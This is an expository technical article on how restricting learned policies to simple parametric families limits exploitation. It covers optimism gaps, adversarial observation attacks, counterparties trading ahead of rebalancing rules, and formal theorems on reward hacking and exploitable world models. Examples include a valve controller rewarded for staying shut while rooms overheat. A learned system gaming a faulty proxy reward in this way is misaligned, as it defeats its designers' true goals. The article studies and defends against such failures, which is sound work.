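# Restricting learned policies to structured parametric families for robustness against exploitation

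## Policies, policy classes and three ways of being exploited

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Engineers call such a rule a controller, and traders call it a strategy. A training procedure learns a policy by searching a set of candidate rules, called the policy class, for one that scores well on some available measure. The designer can include almost any rule a large neural network can represent, or only rules of one fixed form with a few adjustable numbers. Control engineers and portfolio managers have long used narrow sets, partly because a narrow set can leave less to exploit. Exploitation here means gaining from errors in a policy, or in the objective behind it, at the expense of true performance. However, a narrow set may leave out the best rule, and the rules that remain may be easy to predict.

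### A heating controller and a portfolio rule

Consider a controller that reads a room's temperature every fifteen minutes and sets the power of a heat pump. It computes the error e_t, which is the target temperature T* minus the measured one, and applies

u_t = clip(K_P · e_t + K_I · (e_1 + … + e_t), 0, 1).

The first term responds to the present error and the second to the accumulated error. The clip function limits the result to between 0 (off) and 1 (full power). This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller. Its form is fixed, but its parameters, θ = (K_P, K_I, T*), can change. Each setting of θ gives one policy π_θ, and the policy class Π is the set of π_θ for all allowed θ. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compares a baseline PI controller with neural networks that control the same heat pump in a simulated family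 house in Brussels.

A portfolio rule has the same parts. A fund aims to hold 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and trades back to that target whenever the stock share drifts more than two percentage points away. The parameters are the target and the size of the drift allowed. If a $100 million fund starts at its target and its stocks rise 10% while its bonds stay flat, stocks make up $66 million of $106 million, or 62.3%, and the rule sells $2.4 million of stock.

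The true performance J(π) of a policy is its expected total reward in the real environment, usually with later rewards counting for less. For the house, reward might be comfort minus energy cost; for the fund, return after trading costs. Designers rarely know J before they deploy a policy, so training uses a score Ĵ(π), computed from recorded data, a simulator or a measured reward, and selects the policy π̂ in Π with the highest score.

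### The optimizer, the adversary and the counterparty

Harm can come from outside a system, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that it can also come from the optimizer, the training or search procedure. An optimizer has no hostile intent, but it selects whatever scores well, including policies that score well only because the measure is wrong.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, met this problem while designing a learned controller for chilled-water valves in hotels. Their reward combined a comfort penalty with an energy term. They set the bonus for using less energy than the target to zero, because with a positive bonus a valve that stays shut earns reward while the rooms overheat. That fault is in the proxy reward, the measured objective that training maximizes in place of the true one.

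Simulators can mislead an optimizer in the same way. Developers usually train such controllers in a simulator first because exploration in an occupied building is costly, according to the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026). Ali and colleagues' first simulator looked up the seven most similar moments in a building's log. The old control system had opened valves when rooms were hot, and on some units the simulator reproduced that correlation instead of the cooling effect of an open valve. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use also fell as valves opened, though the two rose together in the raw data. Training on those units would have favored opening valves to save energy.

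Recorded data can contain errors. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home field test in which a learned controller used return-air temperature, while the physical thermostat turned the system on and off using its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often stopped the system early, and the controller then learned from biased records.

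The optimism gap, Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), measures robustness against the optimizer. It is the amount by which the chosen policy's training score exceeds its true performance. The gap tends to be positive even when the errors in Ĵ average out over all policies, because the search favors policies whose errors happen to raise their scores. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines reward hacking and model exploitation as cases in which the training score and true performance rank two policies in opposite orders.

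An adversary disturbs the system while it runs. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes attacks on what the policy observes from attacks on the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds. For example, holding a warm cloth to the room sensor attacks the observation, while propping a window open attacks the dynamics. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that attacks on observations alone can make a learned policy fail in an otherwise unchanged environment.

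Worst-case loss measures this vulnerability as J(π) − J(π^wc), where π^wc is the same policy under the most harmful disturbance from a stated set. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measured it on simulated robots, letting attackers shift each observed quantity by a small fixed amount. One policy for a two-legged walker scored about 6,129 undisturbed and 401 under the most damaging family of attacks, a loss of 93%. The attacked scores varied widely between episodes (standard deviation near 2,100). The attackers were learned, 2,328 for each policy, so a stronger attack could still reveal a larger loss.

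A counterparty observes or infers the rule and acts on what the rule will do next. Unlike the other two, it needs no error in the data and no access to the sensors. For example, anyone who knows the 60/40 fund's target and band and the day's returns can work out its $2.4 million sale before it happens. Harvey, writing for the CFA Institute, estimates that about $20 trillion is managed under fixed-target rules and describes many of the trades as effectively public in advance.

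Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025), in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, measured how rebalancing affected US markets from 1997 to 2023. When their signal for overweight stocks rose by one standard deviation, stock returns over the next trading day fell by 16 or 17 basis points (hundredths of a percent), depending on whether the signal tracked bands or calendar dates. Prices recovered almost entirely within two weeks. They estimate that rebalancing investors lose about 8 basis points, or $16 billion, a year. That figure covers all the price pressure from funds trading in the same direction, so it is larger than the profit of traders who trade ahead of the funds. Trading ahead still looked lucrative, since a portfolio built to anticipate the funds had a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) above 1. In their calculations, randomizing the schedule largely removed the cost, with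 everything else held equal. In Fisher College of Business' *Portfolio rebalancing and its unintended consequences*, Melone says that funds make their programs predictable by stating their objectives openly.

Exploitability measures exploitation by a counterparty. It is how much an opponent gains, relative to a stated baseline, by playing a best response, the strategy that does best against a known and fixed policy. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had language models play matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In equilibrium, the first player chooses "Top" half the time. In the version with the largest prize for matching on Top, six models reasoning step by step chose it in 95 to 99.7% of replies. An opponent who always plays "Right" earns 2 units against Top and 1 against Bottom, and so averages 1.95 against a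 player who chooses Top 95% of the time. This is 30% more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.5.

The best response is harder to find in larger games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes it exactly by linear programming and averages the gain over players. The result is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching strategy alone. When exact computation is infeasible, researchers train an opponent instead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained one against an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and the opponent won about 1.0 unit a round against an early version of the agent and about 0.25 against later ones. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) treats any such figure as a lower bound, because a stronger opponent could win more.

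A policy can do well on one measure and badly on another. The 60/40 rule has two parameters and almost nothing to fit, so its optimism gap should be small, but anyone who reads the investment policy can predict and exploit its trades.

### What makes a family structured

A structured parametric family is a policy class with a fixed functional form and adjustable parameters, chosen so that its members have few degrees of freedom or share a known property. Having few parameters limits how closely training can fit chance features of its data, but guarantees little else. The PI controller has three parameters, and some settings of its two gains make the room temperature swing back and forth. A sensor that reads half a degree low adds another half degree to the accumulated error at every step, so the error in the command keeps growing until the heat pump reaches full power or the room warms enough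 to compensate. In the Brussels house, the baseline PI controller averaged 59 Kelvin-hours outside the comfort band per two-week test (one Kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour).

Restricting a policy to a single parameter may not prevent exploitation if the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a three-state example in which each policy is one number, the probability of taking a particular action. Performance rises with that number under one model of the environment and falls over the whole range under another. Training on the second model therefore selects the worst policy for the first.

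Other families have many parameters and a bound that holds for every member. The most common such bound is a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that changing the input by d changes the output by at most L times d. If L is 10% of full power per degree, a half-degree sensor error changes the heat pump's power by at most 5% of full power. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) enforces such a bound in a neural network by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. No layer can then amplify a change in its input, and if the functions between the layers do not amplify it either, L is at most 1 for the whole network. The heating networks of Liebeskind and colleagues have 72,704 connection weights, and the same division would bound a network of that size regardless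 of the weights' values after training.

A third kind of structure makes a bad outcome impossible through the form of the rule. This protects only against an exploiter who needs the excluded behavior. A portfolio network whose final step produces non-negative weights that sum to one can never borrow. Ali and colleagues pass every valve command through a clamp with no learnable parameters, which limits changes to ten percentage points per five-minute step. A valve therefore needs at least 50 minutes to go from fully open to fully shut, whatever the network outputs. The clamp does not stop the valve from eventually shutting and staying shut, which is the policy that the faulty energy bonus would have rewarded.

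### Restriction, penalty, adversarial training and monitoring

A hard restriction removes policies from the class, so training cannot select them however high they score. A penalty keeps them in the class but lowers their score. Training then maximizes Ĵ(π) − w · C(π), where C measures the violation and w is its weight, so it can still select a policy that violates the restriction if Ĵ(π) is high enough. Liebeskind and colleagues tested twelve weights on heating control. At the lowest weights, the best-scoring policy left the heating off, which produced 2,390 Kelvin-hours of violation in two weeks, an average of about seven degrees outside the comfort band. One learning method reduced the violation to 13 Kelvin-hours at w = 2 and to 4 at w = 100, but it used 47% more energy at the higher weight.

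Every controller violated the comfort band even when it was imposed as a hard limit. A test could start outside the band, and the house had no cooling, so no policy could have complied at every step. In the learned versions, training adjusted the penalty weight automatically, and the weight rose to its ceiling of 100 in every run. The limit on the heat pump's power always held because the clip operation acts directly on the command. To restrict what happens in the room, a designer also has to know how the room responds and which states it can start from.

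Penalties can still make a policy much more robust. In experiments by Andam and colleagues, adding a penalty on sensitivity to observations to one training method raised the walker's worst score under attack from 185 to 4,444, while its undisturbed score fell from 6,403 to 4,800. But the walker whose score fell from 6,129 to 401 had trained with that same penalty and no other defense, so one has to test the finished policy to learn whether a penalty has worked.

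Adversarial training changes the experience a policy learns from. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, write it as a game,

max over θ, min over φ, of R(θ, φ),

in which the policy's parameters θ raise the reward R and an opponent's parameters φ lower it. The class of policies stays as large as before, and the protection depends on the opponents met in training. Weak opponents teach little, and overly strong ones can make the task impossible to learn. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller trained against physically impossible conditions, which gives up performance in real flight to prepare for them. They propose averaging over the several worst opponents instead of preparing for the single worst. In the small test environments of Venkatesh and colleagues, adversarial training data on their own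 did little. Most of the robustness came from a decision rule that picks the action with the best worst-case value, and that rule could be too cautious when no attacker was present.

Outside monitoring changes neither the policy class nor the training. The valve system of Ali and colleagues includes a supervisor that takes control from the learned policy when the policy's measured violation rate reaches 60%. The supervisor acts only after violations accumulate, whereas the clamp limits the first bad command. So far both have run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs commands without executing them.

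### The cost of a restriction

Restriction cost is the highest J that any policy could reach minus the highest J within Π. It measures the true performance lost because the best policy lies outside the class. *Generalization Bounds of Surrogate Policies for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2024) studies the same quantity, which it calls policy model misspecification error, and notes that a designer can sometimes bound it by showing that the class contains an algorithm with a known approximation ratio.

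The Brussels house gives a sense of how much performance a restricted policy class can lose. The PI controller has no input for forecasts, so it cannot warm the house before the family comes home, and half of its 59 Kelvin-hours of discomfort fell within two hours of a change in the comfort band. A controller that planned 24 hours ahead used 8% less energy and left 4.3 Kelvin-hours. This comparison favors the planner, which received perfect forecasts and a model fitted to the same simulator used to test it. With poor forecasts, or a model fitted to the wrong house, the planner's extra freedom would also give the optimizer more errors to exploit. A restricted class is therefore the better choice when its protection against exploitation outweighs the performance it loses.

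## Estimation error and the size of the policy class

A restricted policy class limits what the optimizer can exploit because it contains fewer policies whose training scores are badly wrong. A short derivation compares this protection with the performance lost by restricting the class.

### Restriction cost plus twice the largest error

Let π* be the best of all policies, π_Π the best policy in the class Π, and π̂ the policy that training chooses. The shortfall of the chosen policy is J(π*) − J(π̂). Adding and subtracting the same quantities splits it into four brackets:

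J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_Π)] + [J(π_Π) − Ĵ(π_Π)] + [Ĵ(π_Π) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The bracket J(π*) − J(π_Π) is the restriction cost. The bracket Ĵ(π_Π) − Ĵ(π̂) cannot be positive, because training chose π̂ for having the highest score in the class, so dropping it can only raise the total. What remains is the error of the training score on π_Π and its error on π̂. Neither can exceed ε, the largest difference between Ĵ and J for any policy in the class. Therefore

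J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ restriction cost + 2ε.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for policies planned on a learned model of the environment, but the same proof works for any training score. If the search stops short of the highest score, the right-hand side grows by the shortfall. As a class gains policies, its restriction cost falls or stays the same, and ε rises or stays the same.

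How fast ε rises depends on the data. Suppose the environment has |S| states and |A| actions, and the model comes from n observed transitions for each pair of state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

2ε ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. That number sits inside a logarithm and a square root, so modest restrictions buy little. With ten states, two actions and δ = 5%, cutting the class from all 1,024 deterministic policies to a single one lowers the bound by 30%, about as much as doubling the data. With 1,000 states there are 2^1000 policies, and the same cut lowers the bound by a factor of about eight, which would otherwise take some sixty times the data.

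### Selecting the best of many noisy scores

The bound allows for the worst error in the class, and the highest score tends to be much too high even when every score is right on average. Suppose N policies are equally good, and each score is the true performance plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The score of a policy picked in advance is unbiased, but the highest of the N scores exceeds the true performance by about 1.54 on average for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000.

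Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives the expected overestimate for three alternatives as 0.85 when they are equally good, 0.54 when their true values lie one noise standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly than that paper suggested as the alternatives move apart.

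Auctions show the same effect, since the winner is often the bidder who overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes classroom auctions in which the mean winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders earned part of the predicted profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

Overestimating a policy's value causes a loss only when the noise leads the search to choose a worse policy. If all N policies are equally good, the forecast is wrong but any choice is right. When the true values of Smith and Winkler's three alternatives are one standard deviation apart, the search picks the best one 73% of the time. Each mistake loses at least one standard deviation, so the average loss is at least 0.27 standard deviations. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws the same distinction for experiments with two treatments, where a decision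 maker who wants the better outcome needs to choose the right treatment but does not need an accurate estimate of its effect.

The usual remedy is to test the chosen policy on fresh data, which corrects the forecast of its performance but doesn't change the choice. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) make this point about policies that assign treatments to individuals in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. They say the winner's curse is much worse for complex policies, which map many personal characteristics to a treatment. One existing approach shrinks the policy class by merging similar treatments before the search begins, which reduces variance but adds a small bias. They consider this approach ad hoc and workable only for small policy classes.

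The relevant N includes every version that a developer tried and discarded. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) note in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts rarely report how many configurations of a trading strategy they tested on past data, and that investors cannot judge how overfit a strategy is without that number.

The number of policies, N, is less useful for a class with continuous parameters. The PI controller has infinitely many settings, but nearly identical settings get nearly identical scores from the same data, so trying both adds little chance of a score that is high by luck. For such classes, the optimism gap depends on how much the fitted parameters can vary with the data and how much the score changes with the parameters.

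### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a formula for that gap. They work with costs, so an optimistic estimate is one that is too low. Let h(θ; ξ) be the cost of using parameters θ when the observation is ξ, for example one period's asset returns. Training picks the θ̂ with the lowest average cost over n independent observations, while θ* has the lowest expected cost. If the expected cost is smooth and θ is unconstrained, then

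expected true cost of θ̂ − expected training cost of θ̂ ≈ Tr[I⁻¹J] / n,

with an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. The matrix I holds the second derivatives of the expected cost at θ*, and is large when the cost rises steeply as the parameters move away from θ*. The matrix J, which is unrelated to the performance J(π), is the expected value of ∇h∇hᵀ, where ∇h is the gradient of a single observation's cost at θ*. It is large when individual observations pull hard on the parameters. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

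The formula measures how much training on an observation lowers the cost measured on that observation, on average. Including one observation shifts θ̂ by about −I⁻¹∇h/n, which lowers the cost on that observation by ∇hᵀI⁻¹∇h/n. The average of this reduction over observations is Tr[I⁻¹J]/n. Half of the gap is the amount by which the training cost falls below the true cost at θ*, and the other half is real performance lost because θ̂ is not θ*.

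When h is the negative log-likelihood of a correctly specified model, the formula reduces to the number of parameters divided by n. This is the correction in the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard tool for choosing among statistical models.

Constraints lower the gap when the solution lies on their boundary. The observations can then no longer move the parameters across the boundary, so that direction drops out of the trace. A curved boundary also adds to the curvature in I, so the parameters move less in the remaining directions. A constraint that the solution does not touch has no effect at this level of approximation.

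Iyengar and colleagues tested the criterion on a simulated portfolio problem with 40 assets and n = 100 observations. They chose each portfolio to do well under the worst distribution of returns within distance ρ/n of the sample, so a higher ρ meant a more cautious portfolio. Average training cost was lowest at ρ = 0, which is plain optimization on the sample, but the true cost was lowest at ρ = 1, and choosing ρ by the corrected estimate gave that same value. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, overestimated the cost because each round trained on fewer observations.

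That test changed how cautiously the portfolio was chosen and left its 40 weights free. Another test, with ten assets and 50 observations, compared different forms of rule:

| Portfolio rule | Fitted parameters | True optimism gap |
|---|---|---|
| One weight shared by all assets | 1 | 0.036 |
| One weight for each of two asset groups | 2 | 0.070 |
| A free weight for each asset | 10 | 0.091 |
| Weights derived from a fitted normal model of returns | 20 | 0.030 |

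Among the rules fitted directly to the portfolio objective, those with more parameters had larger gaps. The rule with the most parameters had the smallest gap, but its 20 parameters are the means and variances of the returns, which the procedure estimates without using the portfolio's score. An unusual observation still changes these estimates, but in ways that improve the score on that observation less. At this sample size, the correction overestimated the gap of the one-weight rule by 0.014.

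### Forty means, estimated freely or together

An example shows both sides of the tradeoff. A building manager uses n = 100 days of records to set a heating level for each of q = 40 apartments. The level that apartment j needs varies from day to day with mean μ_j and variance σ², independently of the other apartments. The loss is the squared difference between the level set and the level needed, summed over apartments.

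In the free class, each apartment gets its own level, and the best choice is its average need over the 100 days. Each average has a variance of σ²/n, so the expected loss compared with knowing the true means is

qσ²/n = 0.4σ².

In the restricted class, all apartments share one level, the average of all 4,000 records. Its variance is only σ²/(qn). Summed over 40 apartments, that comes to σ²/n = 0.01σ². The restriction cost is D, the sum of squared deviations of the true means from their own average. The expected loss is therefore

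D + σ²/n = D + 0.01σ².

The shared level does better when D < (q − 1)σ²/n = 0.39σ², which means the standard deviation of the apartments' true means must be below about 0.099σ. That is almost exactly the standard error of each apartment's own 100-day average, so separate levels help only if the true means vary by more than this error.

Suppose D = 0.2σ². The free class still has the lower expected training cost, at 39.6σ² a day against 40.19σ² for the shared level. The criterion adds 0.8σ² to the free class and 0.02σ² to the shared level, which gives 40.4σ² and 40.21σ². These are the true expected costs, so the free class is worse by 0.19σ² even though its expected training cost is 0.59σ² lower.

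More data reverses the verdict, because D stays fixed while the estimation error shrinks:

| Days of records | Loss with free levels | Loss with one shared level |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.60σ² | 0.24σ² |
| 100 | 0.40σ² | 0.21σ² |
| 195 | 0.205σ² | 0.205σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.04σ² | 0.201σ² |

The manager could also sort the apartments into g groups and set one level for each. The estimation error would then be gσ²/n, and the restriction error would come only from differences within groups. With four groups and 100 days, the estimation error would be 0.04σ², so grouping would have a lower total error than the single shared level if it reduced D by more than 0.03σ². The manager would have to choose the groups without searching the same records for the best grouping, because that search would enlarge the policy class again.

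### Training on randomly drawn simulators

Robot developers meet the same problem when they train on simulators whose masses, friction coefficients and delays they draw at random. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting error simulation optimization bias. For n sampled simulators it is

E[max over π in Π of Ĵ_n(π)] − max over π in Π of J(π),

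where Ĵ_n is average performance on the sample and J is average performance over all the simulators that could have been drawn. The bias is never negative. The highest score on a sample is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy on that sample, and the latter equals the policy's true performance on average.

Simulation optimization bias measures the winning score against the best performance available in the class, while the optimism gap measures it against the winning policy's own performance. The expected optimism gap is the simulation optimization bias plus the winning policy's expected shortfall from the best performance in the class. In the apartment example, with 100 days of records and free levels, the two parts are 0.4σ² each.

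Even a policy with one parameter can have this bias. Muratore and colleagues imagine a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who wants to fly as low as possible and can adjust only the extension of the spring. The planets differ in gravity and in the catapult's stiffness and initial extension. If the sample contains only Mars, the best setting exactly cancels the Martian catapult's initial extension and the predicted height is zero, but the same setting on Venus launches the person.

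More simulators reduce the bias. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of its average scores over the n + 1 groups formed by leaving out one simulator at a time. The best score a single policy can reach across all the groups cannot exceed the average of the best scores reached by choosing a separate policy for each group. The expected best score in training therefore falls or stays level with each added simulator, while the true optimum does not change. Muratore and colleagues used this result in a stopping rule that ends training once the policy's estimated remaining shortfall is small enough. They used the rule to train policies for a ball-balancing plate and a cart that balances a pole, then ran them on the physical machines without further training.

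The proof requires that each policy's score be right on average. For this to hold on a real robot, the robot has to resemble a typical draw from the simulators. If every simulator leaves out the same flexible joint, sampling more simulators will not reveal the omission.

### Shorter planning horizons

A designer can also restrict the policies without changing their form, by planning less far ahead. A discount factor γ gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and ten for γ = 0.9. Jiang and co-authors showed in 2015 that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning with a discount factor γ′ smaller than γ, even when its performance is judged using γ.

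Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate the argument. Fix the rewards and consider every policy that would be optimal under some possible model of the environment. At γ′ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the same policy is optimal under every model, and errors in the model cannot mislead the planner. As γ′ rises, more policies become optimal under one model or another, up to a possible |A|^|S|. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from planning with γ′ is at most

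(γ − γ′) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) + 2/(1 − γ′)² · √( ln(2|S||A||Π_γ′| / δ) / 2n ),

where Π_γ′ is that set of possibly optimal policies. The fraction before the plus sign bounds the restriction cost, and what follows bounds the estimation error.

Arumugam and colleagues estimated the size of the policy set for random environments with ten states and two actions. Their fitted curve rises from one policy at γ′ = 0 to about 20 at γ′ = 0.99. With δ = 5%, that growth raises the square root in the bound by only about 20%, while the factor 1/(1 − γ′)² grows from 1 to 10,000. In this bound, a short horizon therefore helps mostly because model errors accumulate over fewer steps, and the smaller set of policies contributes little.

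The bound is also too loose for choosing a horizon. For γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 90 from the restriction, although no policy's total reward can exceed 100. On the random environments, using the bound to choose the horizon would mean not planning ahead with fewer than 50,000 samples and planning over the full horizon with more than 900,000.

Arumugam and colleagues built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short trajectories, with 1,000 datasets of each size. Measured performance was best at intermediate discount factors, and the best value rose with the amount of data. Khetarpal and colleagues reproduced this and found that mixing accurate prior knowledge into the model also raised the best discount factor. The best discount factor therefore depends on how accurate the model is, and sample size matters because it affects that accuracy.

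Arumugam and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they planned for an agent that takes a random action some fraction of the time. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data accumulated. They suggest that random actions may work by shortening the planning horizon, because randomness makes distant states harder to predict and so less important to the plan.

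Their last experiment restricted the form of the policy directly. They recorded 40,000 episodes of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently, and trained a neural network to predict the game's next state. They then trained policies in this model, using networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units, and averaged the results over 40 runs. Larger policies kept scoring better in the learned model, but performance in the real game declined beyond about 250 units.

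### Large networks and systematic error

A policy with 250 hidden units in Lunar Lander has about 3,000 connection weights, so the best class in that experiment was much larger than a class of PI controllers. Counting policies is even less informative for larger networks. If every setting of 72,704 weights, each stored in 32 bits, counts as a separate policy, the class has about 2^2,300,000 members. The square root in the error bound then falls below 1 only after about 800,000 samples of every state and action. The bound greatly overstates the danger of estimation error, because many of those settings produce nearly the same behavior and training reaches few of them.

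The Optimizer's Information Criterion does not fill this gap because it needs a reliable estimate of the matrix I. Iyengar and colleagues say this is hard to obtain when a model has many parameters relative to the number of observations, as large neural networks do. They suggest that cross-validation may suit such models better. Finance researchers still disagree about whether return models with very many parameters forecast better or worse than small ones.

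The inequality at the start of this section holds for any kind of error, but the sample-size results assume that errors average out as data accumulate, which systematic errors do not. Sampling noise was probably not the main problem in Lunar Lander, because the recordings covered up to eight million steps. But they came from a single learning algorithm's behavior, and the model had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so it could easily have been wrong in situations that the recordings rarely covered. More episodes of the same kind might not have corrected those errors.

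In the apartment example, suppose that every sensor reads too high by 0.1σ. The free levels and the shared level are both 0.1σ too high in each of the 40 apartments, which adds 0.4σ² to the expected loss of either class. Collecting ten times as many records would not change this added loss, and neither the criterion nor a test on held-back records could detect it, since all the data come from the same sensors. Sharing one level would help only if the sensors erred by different amounts, because averaging would then remove the differences between their errors and leave only the error they have in common.

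If every policy's score is off by the same amount, the error does not affect which policy wins. When the errors differ, the search favors policies whose scores are too high. *Decision System Engineering* makes this point about auctions in which some bidders are more biased than others. A restriction protects against such errors only if it removes the policies with the most inflated scores, so the designer needs some idea of where the reward or the model is wrong.

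## Wrong rewards and wrong models on large and small policy sets

More data cannot remove systematic errors in a reward or world model. These errors do harm when they reverse the ranking of two policies, because training can then move from the better policy to the worse one. Large policy sets almost always contain such reversals. Some small sets contain none, but small size does not guarantee this.

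### Reversed rankings

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy reward hackable on a policy set Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′).

Here the training score Ĵ is the expected total proxy reward. The rewards are unhackable if J and Ĵ never rank two policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same test to world models. The reward stays fixed, J comes from the real environment and Ĵ from the model, and the model is exploitable if J and Ĵ rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

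Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does, which a designer can rarely achieve. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, so it offers nothing to optimize. A useful unhackable proxy is nontrivial and differs from the true reward in some comparisons but reverses none.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The attic, the bedroom and the kitchen each have a true reward of 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than a single counted room. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards become hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers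 the true reward from 2 to 1.

A proxy that gives rooms the wrong weights can cause the same problem as one that omits rooms. A proxy of 1 per room is safe if the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, since any two rooms are then worth more than any one. But if the kitchen's true reward is 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together (2.5), while the proxy ranks those two rooms higher.

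### Why large policy sets contain reversals

The two-room proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If the robot could clean each room with any probability, a policy would consist of three numbers between 0 and 1, and the same proxy would be hackable. For example, raising the attic's probability by 0.01 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.02 raises the expected proxy reward by 0.01 but lowers the expected true reward by 0.01.

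This happens in general. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy that may randomize is a list of |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities. A policy set contains an open subset if it includes a policy that stays in the set under any sufficiently small change to its probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are hackable on such a set unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for world models. Both results assume finitely many states and actions.

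The 2026 proof compares the gradients of J and Ĵ, which give the directions in which true performance and the training score rise fastest at any policy. If the two directions differ, some change in the policy raises one score and lowers the other, as with the attic and the kitchen. Small steps along and against that change produce two policies that the scores rank in opposite orders. Avoiding a reversal therefore requires both gradients to point the same way throughout the open subset. But each score is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions, agreement on a small region extends to the whole policy space. The two scores then rank all policies identically, so they are equivalent.

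Skalse and colleagues had used a simpler argument that relied on total reward being linear in the reward function. It does not carry over to world models, because total reward is not linear in the transition probabilities. A wrong reward can also reverse the ranking of policies in cases where a wrong world model cannot, such as when the reward depends only on the action and each policy always repeats one action.

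Several natural restrictions still allow an open subset of policies. The set of all policies within some margin of the best contains one, and so does the set of all nearly deterministic policies. Bounding a policy's sensitivity to its inputs also leaves an open subset. A policy that gives every action the same probability in every state has zero sensitivity, so its probabilities can all change slightly without breaking the bound.

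These theorems show that reversals exist, but not that they are large or that training will find them. For example, a robot that maximizes the two-room proxy always cleans the attic and the bedroom, which earns at least 2 of the 3 units of true reward. The definition also counts harmless reversals. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that could in principle solve climate change. That policy would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but training on dishwashing is unlikely to find it.

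### What a smaller set can change

A finite policy set, such as the set of all deterministic policies or a menu of ten tested controllers, contains no open subset. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any true reward and almost any finite set. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. This change eventually reverses the ranking of the policies, and two policies must tie before they can swap places. At the first tie, the reward has not reversed the order of any two policies, but its ranking no longer matches that of the true reward.

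*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies a condition missing from this theorem. The policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line. The argument fails, for example, for a set containing A, C, and a third policy that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them. Any reward that gives two of these policies equal value gives all three equal value, so the first tie produces a trivial proxy. The correction is minor, since most finite sets satisfy the condition.

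The theorem does not guarantee that a designer's own proxy is unhackable. For example, the attic-only proxy is hackable even on the robot's eight deterministic policies. There may also be little room for simplification. Skalse and colleagues worked through an environment with two states and two actions in which no reward can tie three of the four deterministic policies without tying all four.

World models have no matching guarantee. The counterexample uses two states, each with one action that earns 1 and one that earns 0. One policy always takes the earning action, another never does, and a third takes the same action in both states and so earns in only one. Under every world model, the first policy ranks highest, the third ranks in the middle, and the second ranks lowest. Every model is therefore equivalent to the real environment, and no useful unexploitable model exists in the formal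 sense. This case is fortunate, since no error in the model could lead an optimizer to choose the wrong policy among these three.

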